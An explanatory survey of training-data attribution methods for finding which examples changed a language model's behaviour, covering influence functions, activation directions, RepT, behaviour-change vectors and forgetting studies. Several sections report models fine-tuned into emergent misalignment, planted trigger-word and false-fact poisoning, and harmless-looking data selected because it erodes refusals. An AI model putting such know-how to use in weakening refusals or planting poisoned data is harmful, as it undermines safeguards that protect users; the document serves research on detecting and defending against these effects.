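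Choosing prompts carefully helps more than adding more of them. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Xiao and Aranguri, studied a version of OLMo 2 that, after DPO, sometimes complied with harmful requests when the prompt also included a harmless instruction such as a word limit. They generated 8,000 harmful prompts and sampled answers from the checkpoints before and after DPO, with and without such an instruction. They kept only the 150 prompts for which the judge found harmful answers from the post-DPO checkpoint with the instruction, but none in the other three conditions. This excluded prompts that the model would have answered harmfully anyway.

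### Replacing the query with a direction

Another option is to measure the behaviour from the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token. Many traits correspond roughly to a direction in activation space, so the activations for answers that show the trait lie further along it. One way to find such a direction is to train a *probe*, a simple linear classifier, on the activations. Another is to train a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, many of which people can interpret.

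Concept Influence uses the position along such a direction v as the behaviour measure. If a(θ, x) stands for the activations at one layer on a text x, the score of a training example z is, up to sign and scale,

∇[ v · a(θ, x) ] · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, z)

The method differs from an ordinary influence function only in the first gradient. It still needs a text x to produce activations, but the words of x now affect the result only by changing the activations' position along v. For the answer about revenge, the top groups of training data were now about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression, and almost all of their influence came from the harmful half of the data.

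Kowal and colleagues then tested whether the rankings predict the results of retraining. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, mixing each with an equal amount of harmless data. Such narrow fine-tuning can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. A judge scored the models' answers from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy. The team then removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, retrained and scored the models again.

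For Qwen and the evil trait, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Training on only the top-ranked 10 to 20 per cent of the data could produce a model more evil than training on all of it. For insecure code, the evil score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and about 10 after training on the top-ranked part. Any method that can tell the harmful half of the dataset from the harmless half would produce part of that increase, because the harmless half dilutes the full dataset. The other results were less uniform. A method that needs less compute was better at finding the causes of sycophancy in Qwen on two datasets, and insecure code did not misalign Llama at all.

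### What the cheaper versions leave out

The method that takes less compute is *Projection Difference*, which comes from earlier work on persona vectors, the directions that correspond to character traits. Kowal and colleagues derive it from Concept Influence in three steps, each of which leaves something out.

They start by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix. The score becomes v · M∇ₐℓ(z), where ∇ₐℓ(z) is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. The matrix M translates a push on the activations for the training text into its effect on the activations for the query. Next they replace M with the identity as well. This assumes that training on z shifts the activations on every other text in the same way, which is exactly what one would like to find out. Finally, they replace the gradient with the difference between the activations on the training answer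 y and on the model's own answer y′ to the same prompt:

Projection Difference(z) = v · [ a(y) − a(y′) ]

An even simpler version, *Vector Filter*, leaves out the model's own answer and uses v · a(y), so it can give a high score to an example that teaches the model nothing because the model already answers that way. This may be why Projection Difference did well on sycophancy, since Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic before fine-tuning.

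Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with Vector Filter, 142 with Projection Difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence, not counting the time spent on the Hessian. The two faster methods did well when the training data resembled the test questions. When the harmful data were wrong mathematics solutions, Vector Filter sometimes failed to find them at all, and Projection Difference was less reliable than influence functions. We should expect this if the problem is M, because a shared shift in activations is least plausible between mathematics problems and questions about revenge.

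On ordinary data, however, Vector Filter did best, although it needs the least compute. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, 2 to 3 per cent of them toxic. Training on the whole collection raised the score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and the evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 per cent that Vector Filter rated safest raised the instruction score just as much, but the evil score only to 0.8. Some of this difference in evil scores may come from training on less data, because the evil score rose with the amount of data.

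A direction can also mislead if it captures more than the behaviour. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict which tasks a model prefers while it plays one character, then applied them while it played another. In all 30 pairings, the predictions were biased towards the preferences of the character the probe was trained on. A refusal probe trained only on questions about weapons could similarly be biased towards weapons. One check is to add the direction to the model's activations (*steering*) and see whether the behaviour appears without unwanted effects.

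### Representation gradient tracing

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes *representation gradient tracing*, or RepT, which needs neither a probe nor the gradient of every parameter. It gives each training example and the query a signature made of two lists of numbers from one layer. The first is the activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarise what the model has read. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the answer, which shows how to change those activations to make the answer more likely. An example's score is the cosine between its signature and the query's. RepT uses the layer whose activations differ most from those of the layer before, or the last layer if no layer stands out.

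To test it, Li and colleagues planted bad examples in clean instruction data, fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and checked how many of the top 100 examples were planted ones. For Llama-2-7B the results were:

| Planted data | Share of the dataset | Best other method | RepT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5% | 43% | 99.6% |
| Answers changed by a trigger word | 5% | 9% | 99.9% |
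| Silver replaced by sodium | 10% | 39% | 94% |
| Canada replaced by Korea | 10% | 34% | 92% |

RepT can also score single tokens. In the silver example, it pointed to "Na", the symbol for sodium, in the training answers. RepT is fast because it doesn't store parameter gradients. For Llama-2-7B with all parameters fine-tuned, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140 hours.

These figures are impressive, but finding planted examples is easier than explaining an unplanned change. The planted examples closely resembled the test queries, sharing harmful requests, a trigger word or a false fact, so a method that only recognised similar prompts might also do well. The researchers did not remove the top-ranked examples and retrain the model. The signature also covers only the point where the answer begins. If a model starts its answers as before but now ends them with flattery, the first token may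 not reflect the change.

### The behaviour-change vector

Xiao and Aranguri work directly with the two checkpoints. Let r₀ be the earlier checkpoint's answer to a prompt, and r₁ the later checkpoint's. They feed the prompt with each answer through the *earlier* checkpoint, average the activations at one layer over the answer's tokens, and subtract:

behaviour-change vector = mean activation on r₁ − mean activation on r₀

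A DPO example has a preferred and a rejected answer, so it gets a matching vector, also from the earlier checkpoint:

datapoint vector = mean activation on the preferred answer − mean activation on the rejected answer

An example's score is the cosine between its vector and the behaviour's vector. A high score means that the preferred answer differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the new behaviour differs from the old. A negative score means that the example favours the old behaviour. For the OLMo 2 behaviour, the behaviour's vector was the average of the vectors of the 150 selected prompts. A second version kept the 150 vectors separate and scored each example by its best match, which suits a behaviour that takes several forms.

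The later checkpoint's answer is read in the earlier checkpoint because reading each answer in its own model would add everything else that DPO changed about the activations, including changes unrelated to this behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri compared the two options by steering the earlier checkpoint. With both answers read in the earlier checkpoint, adding the vector raised the rate of harmful answers from near zero to 29 per cent on prompts with the extra instruction, and had little effect on the same requests without it. With each answer read in its own model, the rate was only 19 per cent. They also chose the layer by steering. Of layers 16 to 26, 19 and 20 worked best, and they used layer 20.

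Ranking all 378,341 preference pairs took 12 hours on one H100 graphics processor and cost about $30. LESS took 128 hours, and having a language model rate each pair for toxicity cost about $500.

### Similar direction, unknown effect

The cosine compares only the directions of vectors and does not model the training steps. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, one for compliance and one for length, and the behaviour-change vector was (3, 1). A pair with the vector (2, 0) scores 0.95, and so does a pair with the vector (0.02, 0), whose two answers are almost the same. A pair with the vector (0, 4), whose answers differ only in length, still scores 0.32.

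Like an influence function, the score also does not depend on when DPO used the pair, or whether it did at all. As the model learns during DPO to separate the two answers in a pair, the pair's gradient shrinks, but its score does not. The cosine picks out candidate pairs, but it measures neither a pair's share of the change nor the effect of removing it. Only retraining can show whether the candidates caused the change. Xiao and Aranguri retrained OLMo 2 after removing the top-ranked pairs or swapping their answers, and the harmful behaviour became rarer.

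Training text can be similar to a test problem without affecting the model's behaviour on it. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on web text that contained copies of some problems from a mathematics benchmark. The model memorised only some of these problems. A text encoder built for data attribution found the copy for 90 per cent of the memorised problems and 94 per cent of the others, so finding a copy did not show whether the model had memorised the problem.

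The same researchers measured how well various scores predict the effect of data on a fine-tuned model's loss. On four datasets, a plain comparison of representations had an LDS between 0.01 and 0.12, while LESS had one between 0.10 and 0.26. The plain comparison used whole examples rather than differences between two answers, so its results are weak evidence about behaviour-change vectors. But they are a reason not to trust similarity between activations until someone has tested it by retraining. STRIDE also uses activations, but it roughly simulates training. For many random subsets of the data, it learns a small adjustment that improves the model's predictions on that subset, and measures how the adjustment changes the loss on the query. It then calculates scores for single examples from these changes. Its LDS was between 0.16 and 0.40.

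### Finding changes nobody was looking for

A behaviour-change vector can be computed for any prompt that the two checkpoints answer differently, so nobody has to notice the behaviour first. Xiao and Aranguri took random prompts from real users and random preference pairs, 350 of each in their main example. They put the cosines, computed from the activations of all layers together, in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair. They then reordered the rows with *Ward's method*, which starts with each row as its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the variation within groups. They reordered the columns the same way. Prompts whose answers changed in similar ways end up next to each other, as do the pairs that match them.

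In OLMo 2, one block contained answers that now had bold headings, and another contained longer replies to greetings. A third contained harmful requests that included detailed instructions, some of them word limits. The model used to refuse these requests and now answered them. The matching preference pairs marked a compliant answer as preferred and a refusal as rejected, which suggested that training on them had caused the change.

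Separate measurements confirmed the two harmless changes. Replies to 16 short greetings grew from about 20 to about 34 tokens, and bold markers rose from about 1.1 to 6.1 per answer. Similar blocks appeared in other random samples. In OLMo 3, the method found a group of role-play prompts on which harmful answers rose from 39 to 70 per cent after DPO. These percentages come from the prompts that formed the group, so the increase on new role-play prompts could be smaller.

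A person still has to read each block and decide what its members have in common. Rare behaviours are also easy to miss. If one prompt in a thousand triggers a behaviour, a sample of 350 prompts has only a 30 per cent chance of including at least one that does.

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) looks for structure in the training gradients alone, so it doesn't need to sample prompts. The method breaks each example's gradient down into a few shared directions, or *atoms*. It produced 500 atoms from 5,000 instruction examples. The clearest corresponded to types of task, such as short factual questions, grammar correction and arithmetic. Some atoms could be used to steer the model, and one raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33 to 94 per cent. But the examples behind most atoms had little in common. Only 43 of the 500 atoms had an average cosine similarity above 0.1 between the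 gradients of their top examples. An atom also describes what the data teach, which the model may already have known at the earlier checkpoint. To find out whether a behaviour changed, one still has to measure it at both checkpoints.

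## Does an example's effect depend on when it was seen?

What a model learns from an example depends on what it already knows, so the same text can improve the model's performance on a query at one stage of training and worsen it at another. Influence functions and comparisons of activations don't account for this, because they give an example the same score whether the model saw it just after the first checkpoint or just before the second.

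A model with two parameters shows how. Let a be how strongly the model predicts animal features, such as being able to move, and let m be how far it leans towards mammal features over bird features. The model uses the same a and m for every animal. The loss on the training example "dog" is ½(a − 2)² + ½(m − 1)², and the loss on the query "sparrow" is ½(a − 2)² + ½(m + 1)². Both need a = 2, but the dog needs m = 1 and the sparrow needs m = −1. While m is 0, the gradient dot product of the two is

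(a − 2)² − 1

At the earlier checkpoint (a = 0) this is 3, so the dog is a proponent. A step on the dog lowers the sparrow's loss because the model mostly learns that both are animals. At the later checkpoint (a = 2) it is −1, so the dog is an opponent. The model has already learned that both are animals, so it can only learn from the dog that dogs are mammals, which makes its prediction for the sparrow worse.

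### Measuring influence by adding noise

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, followed such reversals through training. They used the *Bayesian influence function* (BIF), which compares losses over a cloud of models around a checkpoint. To produce the cloud, one starts at the checkpoint and takes many gradient steps on training data, adding random noise to each step and pulling the parameters back towards the checkpoint so that they stay close to it. Along the way, one records the loss on the training example z and the loss on the query q. The score is

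BIF(z, q) = −Cov( ℓ(θ, z), ℓ(θ, q) )

where Cov is the covariance over the cloud. If the two losses rise and fall together, giving z more weight in training would also lower the query's loss. The minus sign means that a helpful example has a negative score, the opposite of TracIn's convention.

The BIF is related to the earlier methods. For a small cloud, the covariance is roughly ∇ℓ(θ, q) · Σ∇ℓ(θ, z), where Σ describes how far the cloud spreads in each direction. If the loss around the checkpoint is a quadratic bowl with Hessian H, Σ is proportional to (H + cI)⁻¹, where c grows with the strength of the pull towards the checkpoint. The BIF is then a damped influence function, apart from its scale. But it doesn't require inverting a Hessian, and it remains well defined at a checkpoint where training has not converged. It also scores every pair of tokens without extra computation. Unlike EK-FAC,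 it has no fitting stage, but it needs more computation per query, so it suits studying a few examples at many checkpoints.

A BIF describes one checkpoint, so it gives a score even to examples the model has not seen yet. Comparing BIFs across checkpoints shows when the model's sensitivity to an example changes.

### What theory predicts at a transition

Lee, Smith and colleagues based their predictions on singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models whose loss has flat directions. The theory describes learning as a shift of probability between regions of parameter space, called *phases*. With little data, the probability is concentrated on a simple solution that fits less well. As data accumulate, fit matters more than simplicity, and the probability can move abruptly to a phase whose solution is more complex but fits better.

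During such a move, the cloud contains models from both phases. Let π be the probability of the new phase. The covariance then splits into two parts:

Cov = (average covariance within each phase) + π(1 − π) × (drop in z's loss) × (drop in q's loss)

Each drop is the average loss in the old phase minus the average loss in the new one. The second part is zero when π is 0 or 1 and largest at π = 0.5, halfway through the transition. It is also largest for the examples whose losses differ most between the phases.

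Suppose z's loss is 3 in the old phase and 1 in the new. The loss on one query falls from 2 to 1, while the loss on another rises from 1 to 2. Let the covariance within each phase be 0.1 for both queries:

| Probability of the new phase | Covariance, query that improves | Covariance, query that gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
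| 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The two predictions are that influence can peak at a transition and that it can change sign. For the second query, z is slightly helpful before and after the transition but harmful during it. The sign can also change permanently if the covariance within the new phase differs from the covariance within the old one.

It is less certain that this account explains what happens in real training. Developers train models with SGD or Adam, not Bayesian updating, and Lee, Smith and colleagues call the link between the two their main theoretical gap. In addition, the BIF agreed best with retraining in their small test network when the pull towards the checkpoint was strong. A cloud held that tightly is unlikely to reach a second phase, so the peaks they measured may come from something other than the second term. The two-parameter model has a sign change even though it has no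 phases.

### Dogs, cats and sparrows

The test network had two linear layers and learned the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. Earlier work had shown that such a network learns broad distinctions first, separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. This happens because the broad distinctions account for more of the variation in the data, and gradient descent learns the strongest patterns first.

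The dog's influence followed this order. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, training on the dog helped it learn about the sparrow and hindered it on the pine. When the network moved on to telling mammals from birds, training on the dog began to hinder it on the sparrow. This harm peaked around the time the network's internal representations of mammals and birds separated.

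Lee, Smith and colleagues checked this by training the network without the dog and comparing the losses on the other items throughout training. The differences in loss rose, fell and changed sign in a pattern similar to the BIF's. Their main comparison uses the sampling settings that best matched retraining, so it somewhat overstates the agreement. However, a formula they derived for the network's learning and damped influence functions both showed the same pattern, so the sign changes do not depend on the BIF.

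In another experiment, they removed the dog for only 100 of the 10,000 epochs and varied when the removal began. Removing it around epoch 3,000 harmed learning about the cat the most, and removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. The sparrow's critical period came earlier than the cat's, as expected if the network learns to separate mammals from birds before it separates dogs from cats. They summed the differences in loss over the 100 epochs of the removal, so the experiment measures the immediate effect of removing the dog, not how much of that effect remained at the end of training.

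Adding up scores over a window can hide these reversals. Lee, Smith and colleagues point out that positive and negative contributions may cancel in TracIn and in unrolling. The total can still be a good estimate of the overall effect, but it may be near zero for an example that first helped and then harmed. In pretraining, where most documents appear once, this happens mainly when one adds up the scores of a group of similar documents. Keeping the score from each step reveals the cancellation.

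### The same tokens at different times

The language-model experiments used Pythia, a family of models with 154 public checkpoints each and a known order of training data. For the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, Lee, Smith and colleagues sorted tokens by their role in the text, such as opening brackets, closing brackets and word endings. They measured the average influence between these classes at a series of checkpoints.

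On average, opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training, but soon harmed each other as the model learned to tell them apart. When the researchers separated the brackets by shape, they found that opening and closing brackets of the same shape came to help each other later in training for curly, square and angle brackets, but not for parentheses.

Their most detailed results concern *induction*, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs", a model with this ability predicts "Dalloway" next. *Induction heads* account for much of this ability. An attention head is a component that copies information from earlier tokens. An induction head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it.

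In Pythia, tokens that continue such patterns began to influence each other after about 128 steps. The influence grew until around step 30,000 and then declined, which matches earlier findings about induction heads. The public checkpoints were too far apart to show the start clearly, so the researchers trained another 14-million-parameter model and saved it every 100 steps. Influence between repeated sequences of random tokens rose sharply as the induction heads formed. But the heads' scores started to rise just before the influence did, so measuring the heads directly would have revealed the transition at least as early.

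A final experiment shows most directly that timing can reverse an effect. The researchers trained a model with 3 million parameters several times, with the same starting parameters and data order. In each run, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four for a different period of 500 steps. Without this change, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight in the earliest periods delayed them or prevented stable heads from forming. Between steps 2,000 and 2,500, it had little effect on when they formed. From step 4,000 or 5,000, it made them form sooner, in some cases by step 5,000. Each period was tested in only one run, so the boundaries between harmful and helpful periods could lie elsewhere with different starting parameters.

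### Tracing induction heads to training samples

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the particular training samples that make an induction head form. Their score is an influence function with two changes. The behaviour measure is the head's own contribution to the correct next token on repeated random sequences, and the gradients and curvature cover only that head's parameters:

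score(z) = ∇f(head) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, z), up to sign, over the parameters of the head

They trained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and saved checkpoints often enough to find the period in which the head formed. For the smallest model, that period was steps 1,000 to 1,999. They scored all 1,024,000 training sequences from those steps and selected the 100,000 with the highest scores.

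The highest-scoring samples were full of repetition, such as XML files, LaTeX, program code, database records and meaningless strings like "AczgAczgAczg". When Chen, Luo and Pan retrained without the gradients of the top samples, the heads formed later or more weakly. When they inserted extra copies, the heads formed sooner. Removing or adding the same number of random samples had almost no effect. The top-scored samples still had the largest effect when compared with samples matched for repeated word sequences, subject area and variety of tokens, so the scores capture more than simple repetition.

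However, the heads eventually became about equally strong in all the runs. The removal effect of these samples is therefore large if the later checkpoint falls during the transition and small if it comes well after. Someone who compared models halfway through could conclude that XML files caused induction, even though a later comparison would show that the files hardly mattered. The head grew stronger even when the researchers masked a random 95 per cent of the samples in the period. They conclude that many ordinary texts push the model towards induction, and that highly repetitive texts mainly change how fast it gets there.

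They also report that high-scoring samples were spread evenly over the period, although the head appeared abruptly. This is weak evidence about timing, because we would expect an even spread when the training data are in random order and the algorithm scores every sample at one set of parameters. In a better test, they replaced the high-scoring samples of steps 1,400 to 1,500 with high-scoring ones from earlier or later in the run. Samples from every stage worked better than random ones.

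This is compatible with the finding that extra weight on induction tokens helps only at the right time. The replacement test varied which training steps the samples came from and used all of them in the same hundred steps, while the weighting experiment varied when the model trained on them. A sample from step 1,900 can be as useful as one from step 1,000, even though both would have more effect at one stage of training than at another.

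The patterns also carried over to other models. Chen, Luo and Pan had a language model describe the structure of the top 2,000 samples from the 14-million-parameter model and write programs that generated similar text. Adding this text raised the induction score at the end of the period in all four models. The 160-million-parameter model's score rose from 0.508 to 0.558, compared with 0.521 when the added text was based on that model's own top samples.

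The score omits effects that reach the head through other parts of the model. For instance, an induction head relies on earlier heads that record which token came before, and a sample may help mainly by training those earlier heads. In larger models, a task can also shift between heads. After an intervention on the 160-million-parameter model, some heads lost strength while others gained it, and one head's induction score fell by 0.26. A sample can therefore seem decisive for one head but make little difference to what the whole model can do. Chen, Luo and Pan also measured how well the models used long contexts. This ability rose and fell with the induction heads, though they acknowledge that other factors could have contributed.

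### Which periods of pretraining matter most

Wang and colleagues used their data value embeddings to estimate how much each pretraining batch influenced the final validation loss of their 410-million-parameter Pythia model. They divided each batch's influence by the learning rate at the time. Influence was very high for a short period at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually until the end.

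They explain the last two stages by redundancy. The earlier a document appears, the more later batches there are from which the model can learn the same things. Unlike in forgetting, the model still has the knowledge, but it would have acquired it without that document. The first batches are an exception because their gradients are so large that much of their effect survives.

In a smaller example, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for three epochs on Wikipedia articles and used one of the training texts, about a military video game, as the query. That text had the highest score after the second and third epochs. After the first, a text about the history of war ranked above it, because the model had seen the query text during the low-influence stretch. A search for the source of a passage could therefore miss an exact copy if the model saw the copy during such a stretch.

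To test the pattern, they trained Pythia-410M while choosing batches whose gradients matched those of validation data. Choosing batches this way only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as doing so throughout. Doing so only in the first 2,000 steps, less than 4 per cent of training, gave about half of the full benefit. This supports the idea that data matter more at some points in training than at others, but it tests a way of selecting data, not the scores of individual documents. Those scores are also based on the formula for SGD, not Adam.

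*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* avoids choosing a query. It scores a batch by how much closer it moves the parameters to their final values θ*:

contribution = |θ* − θₜ|² − |θ* − θₜ₊₁|²

In the earlier one-parameter model, which moves from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5, A contributes 2.25 − 0.25 = 2 and B contributes 0.25. Like shares, these contributions add up, in this case to the squared distance between the two checkpoints. To divide a batch's contribution among its examples, the method treats training as SGD and uses each example's gradient.

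For a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the average contribution was largest around step 40,000 of 143,000. No more than roughly 1 per cent of examples moved the parameters away from their final values before about step 70,000, but 8 to 10 per cent did near the end. In the first half of training, texts about computers and science were common among the lowest 5 per cent of contributions. Later they became more common among the highest, while books and literature became more common among the lowest. This shift was broadly similar across 18 training runs with different model sizes, starting parameters and data orders.

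These results are consistent with the low-influence stretch that Wang and colleagues found. An example in the middle of training can have a large share in moving the parameters towards their final values but a small removal effect, because later examples would have moved them there without it.

One can apply the method to a window by using the later checkpoint as θ*. The scores then show which examples moved the model towards that checkpoint, but not which ones changed a given behaviour, because the behaviour may depend on a tiny part of the total movement. Results for early training are also the least reliable, because the approximation from sparse checkpoints is weaker there. For steps 1,000 to 2,000 of a small model, its correlation with the exact scores was only 0.62.

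### Comparing texts the model has and has not seen

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) studies timing without gradients. It measures how much training on a batch improves a model's predictions of the texts in that batch, and how much of that improvement remains at later checkpoints. The method requires only the log-probabilities of some texts at each saved checkpoint.

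The difficulty is that a model gets better at predicting most texts as training continues, including those it never sees. Lesci and colleagues handled this with *difference-in-differences*, a method from econometrics. It measures how much the predictions of the batch's texts improved, and subtracts the improvement on held-out texts over the same period:

effect = (batch after − batch before) − (held-out after − held-out before)

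With invented average log-probabilities per token, the calculation looks like this:

| | Just before the batch | Just after | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts in the batch | −2.60 | −2.40 | −2.30 |
| Held-out texts | −2.50 | −2.48 | −2.25 |
| Estimated effect of the batch | | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The effect is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18 at first and later falls to 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. The subtraction corrects for the batch's texts having been harder to predict from the start. Comparing only the final values would wrongly suggest that training on the batch had made its texts harder to predict, since −2.30 is lower than −2.25.

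The method relies on *parallel trends*, the assumption that if the model had not trained on the batch, its predictions of the batch's texts would have improved, on average, as much as its predictions of the held-out texts. Random assignment of texts to batches makes this plausible. The assumption could fail if the held-out texts came from a different source on which the model improves at a different rate. The method also assumes that a batch has no effect before the model trains on it. The training step itself cannot have an earlier effect, but near copies of a text in earlier batches can make the model familiar with it, and training on the batch would then improve the model's predictions of that text less.

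Lesci and colleagues found that a batch had a stronger and longer-lasting effect in larger Pythia models. The effect also depended on the learning rate and the batch's position in training. These trends were stable enough across model sizes to predict a large model's trends from those of smaller ones. The number of steps before a batch's effect disappears is therefore not fixed, and a number measured in one run may not apply to another with a different learning rate schedule.

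The estimate is an average over a batch, so it cannot show the effect of any single example. It also covers only the effect on the batch's own texts. If a batch teaches a general skill, predictions of the held-out texts improve too, and the subtraction removes that improvement.

The design could still help explain a change in behaviour if one can divide the test questions into those the window's data covered and those it didn't. For example, one could compare how much accuracy rose on facts mentioned in the window with how much it rose on other facts. The parallel-trends assumption would be harder to defend, because the facts that appear in a window tend to be common ones, which the model may already have been learning faster.

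## How is a lost behaviour traced?

After fine-tuning, a model may comply with requests that it used to refuse, or fail to name a capital city that it used to name correctly. The training data between the two checkpoints may contain examples that teach the opposite behaviour, such as helpful answers to harmful requests. It may contain only unrelated examples whose updates happen to change parameters that the behaviour depends on, which researchers call *interference*. Or it may lack the kind of example that maintained the behaviour earlier in training. Searching for examples that teach the opposite works in the first case, because each one has a clearly negative attribution score. With interference or missing data, there may be no such example.

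### Many small pushes

Suppose a model has two parameters. One is its skill at arithmetic, k. The other, r, is the log-odds that it refuses a harmful request, which is 0 when refusing and complying are equally likely. At the earlier checkpoint r is 2, so the model refuses 88 per cent of the time. The window holds 300 arithmetic problems and 5 answers that comply with a harmful request, and all the steps have about the same length:

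| Examples | Change in k, each | Change in r, each | Change in r, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 arithmetic problems | 0.1 | −0.01 | −3 |
| 5 compliant answers | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

At the later checkpoint r is −1.5, and the model refuses 18 per cent of the time. The five compliant answers top the list of opponents, each scoring ten times as high as any arithmetic problem. But retraining without them raises the refusal rate only to 27 per cent, while retraining without the arithmetic problems raises it to 82 per cent. Together, the arithmetic problems caused six sevenths of the fall in r, although each contributed less than 0.3 per cent of it.

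Seeing this requires adding up the scores of the whole group. The sum is exact here because these examples don't interact, unlike the near copies A and B.

The small pushes must also be in the same direction. If each arithmetic problem moved r up or down by 0.01 at random, r would typically move by only 0.17 over the 300 steps. It would take 90,000 steps for r to typically move by 3.

Suppose that earlier training had included one refusal for every ten arithmetic problems, and that each refusal raised r by 0.1, which was enough to hold r steady. Adding 30 refusals to the window would then cancel the effect of all 300 arithmetic problems. Both the arithmetic problems and the missing refusals are therefore correct explanations for the lost behaviour, but a developer who needs the arithmetic data will find the second more useful.

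### Whether the capability is gone

A model can stop showing a behaviour while still being able to produce it. The investigator then has to explain why a different answer became more likely. One way to check whether the ability remains is to retrain the later checkpoint briefly on some old examples and test it on others. If the test used the same examples, the model could pass by learning those answers again.

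*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) studied a model that had learned one task and was then trained on another. Accuracy on the first task fell sharply within the first 150 steps of training on the second. After brief retraining, however, accuracy returned to nearly 100 per cent for checkpoints from those 150 steps and to 96 per cent for the last checkpoint.

Changing the prompt is quicker and sometimes restores a lost capability, but if it fails, the capability may still be there. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that after Llama-2-7B-chat was trained on a series of tasks, its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 9 points without worked examples in the prompt and by 35 points with them. Even so, the paper concludes that the new tasks had overshadowed the old abilities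 rather than overwritten them.

A model's default habits can change much more than its knowledge. *CapTrack* (2026) measures the two separately. After instruction fine-tuning on legal data, knowledge scores fell by 4 per cent for Llama models and 11 per cent for Gemma models, while the use of bullets, tables and similar formatting fell by 41 and 47 per cent respectively.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) show how unrelated data can hide knowledge. They trained a small model on invented biographies. The home towns, employers and other details of the people in set A came from one half of the possible answers, and those of the people in set B came from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose details all came from B's half. Recall of the A facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly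 declined. When the new details came from both halves, recall only declined slowly. The collapse was therefore due to a property of the whole dataset rather than any single biography.

This happens for the same reason as in the arithmetic example. Each new fact pushes the model's internal states for all facts towards the new answers. The shared part of these pushes adds up, while the parts specific to each fact mostly cancel. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. In OLMo 2 1B, they removed the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix, which restored most of the old facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This is good causal evidence of interference, although it comes from only one pretrained model.

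Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, studied the slow decline. They pretrained models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on sentences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules, because probabilities sum to 1 and every sentence that used a kept rule made the omitted ones a little less likely. The models could still interpret text that used the omitted rules, and lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

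Lowering the learning rate shows that the two losses have different causes. At a third of the learning rate, the models took about three times as long to stop using the rules, as expected from updates that push steadily in one direction. They took about nine times as long to lose the ability to interpret the rules, as expected from random updates that partly cancel. Luo and colleagues conclude that accumulated noise caused the slow loss. In a particular run, each example still has some effect on such a loss, but reshuffling the data would change that effect, so ranking the examples reveals little.

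How quickly a model relearns a behaviour helps to tell the two apart. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a bilingual English and French model on English alone, and it stopped producing French well before step 100. If they returned French to the training data before about step 100, the model recovered it immediately. If they returned it later, the model relearned it much less easily.

### Harmless-looking data that weakens refusals

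Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even if the data contain nothing harmful. In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson searched two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, for the examples responsible. They gave an example a high score if its gradient at the earlier checkpoint resembled those of harmful answers more than those of refusals. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused practically all harmful test requests. After fine-tuning on only the 100 highest-scored examples, it complied with 67 per cent of the requests when the examples came from Alpaca and 53 per cent when they came from Dolly. With 100 random examples, the figures were 13 and 8 per cent.

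Similarity to harmful answers was not enough by itself to identify the examples that weaken refusals. When He and colleagues left out the comparison with refusals, the lowest-scored Alpaca examples weakened refusals slightly more than the highest-scored ones. An example's gradient can resemble a harmful answer's simply because both examples train the model to answer at all.

These experiments show that training only on the selected examples can weaken a model's refusals, but not what would happen if those examples were removed from the full dataset, where many others may have a similar effect. *DataShield* (2026) has the same limitation. It scores examples by how far they shift the model's activations towards compliance, and compares models fine-tuned on the 1,000 highest-scored examples with models fine-tuned on the 1,000 lowest-scored. SEAL, a 2025 method that Reddy, Abbas and colleagues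 (2026) describe in *Follow the Gradient*, comes closer to estimating the effect of removal. It learns which examples to favour so that the trained model has a low loss on safe answers.

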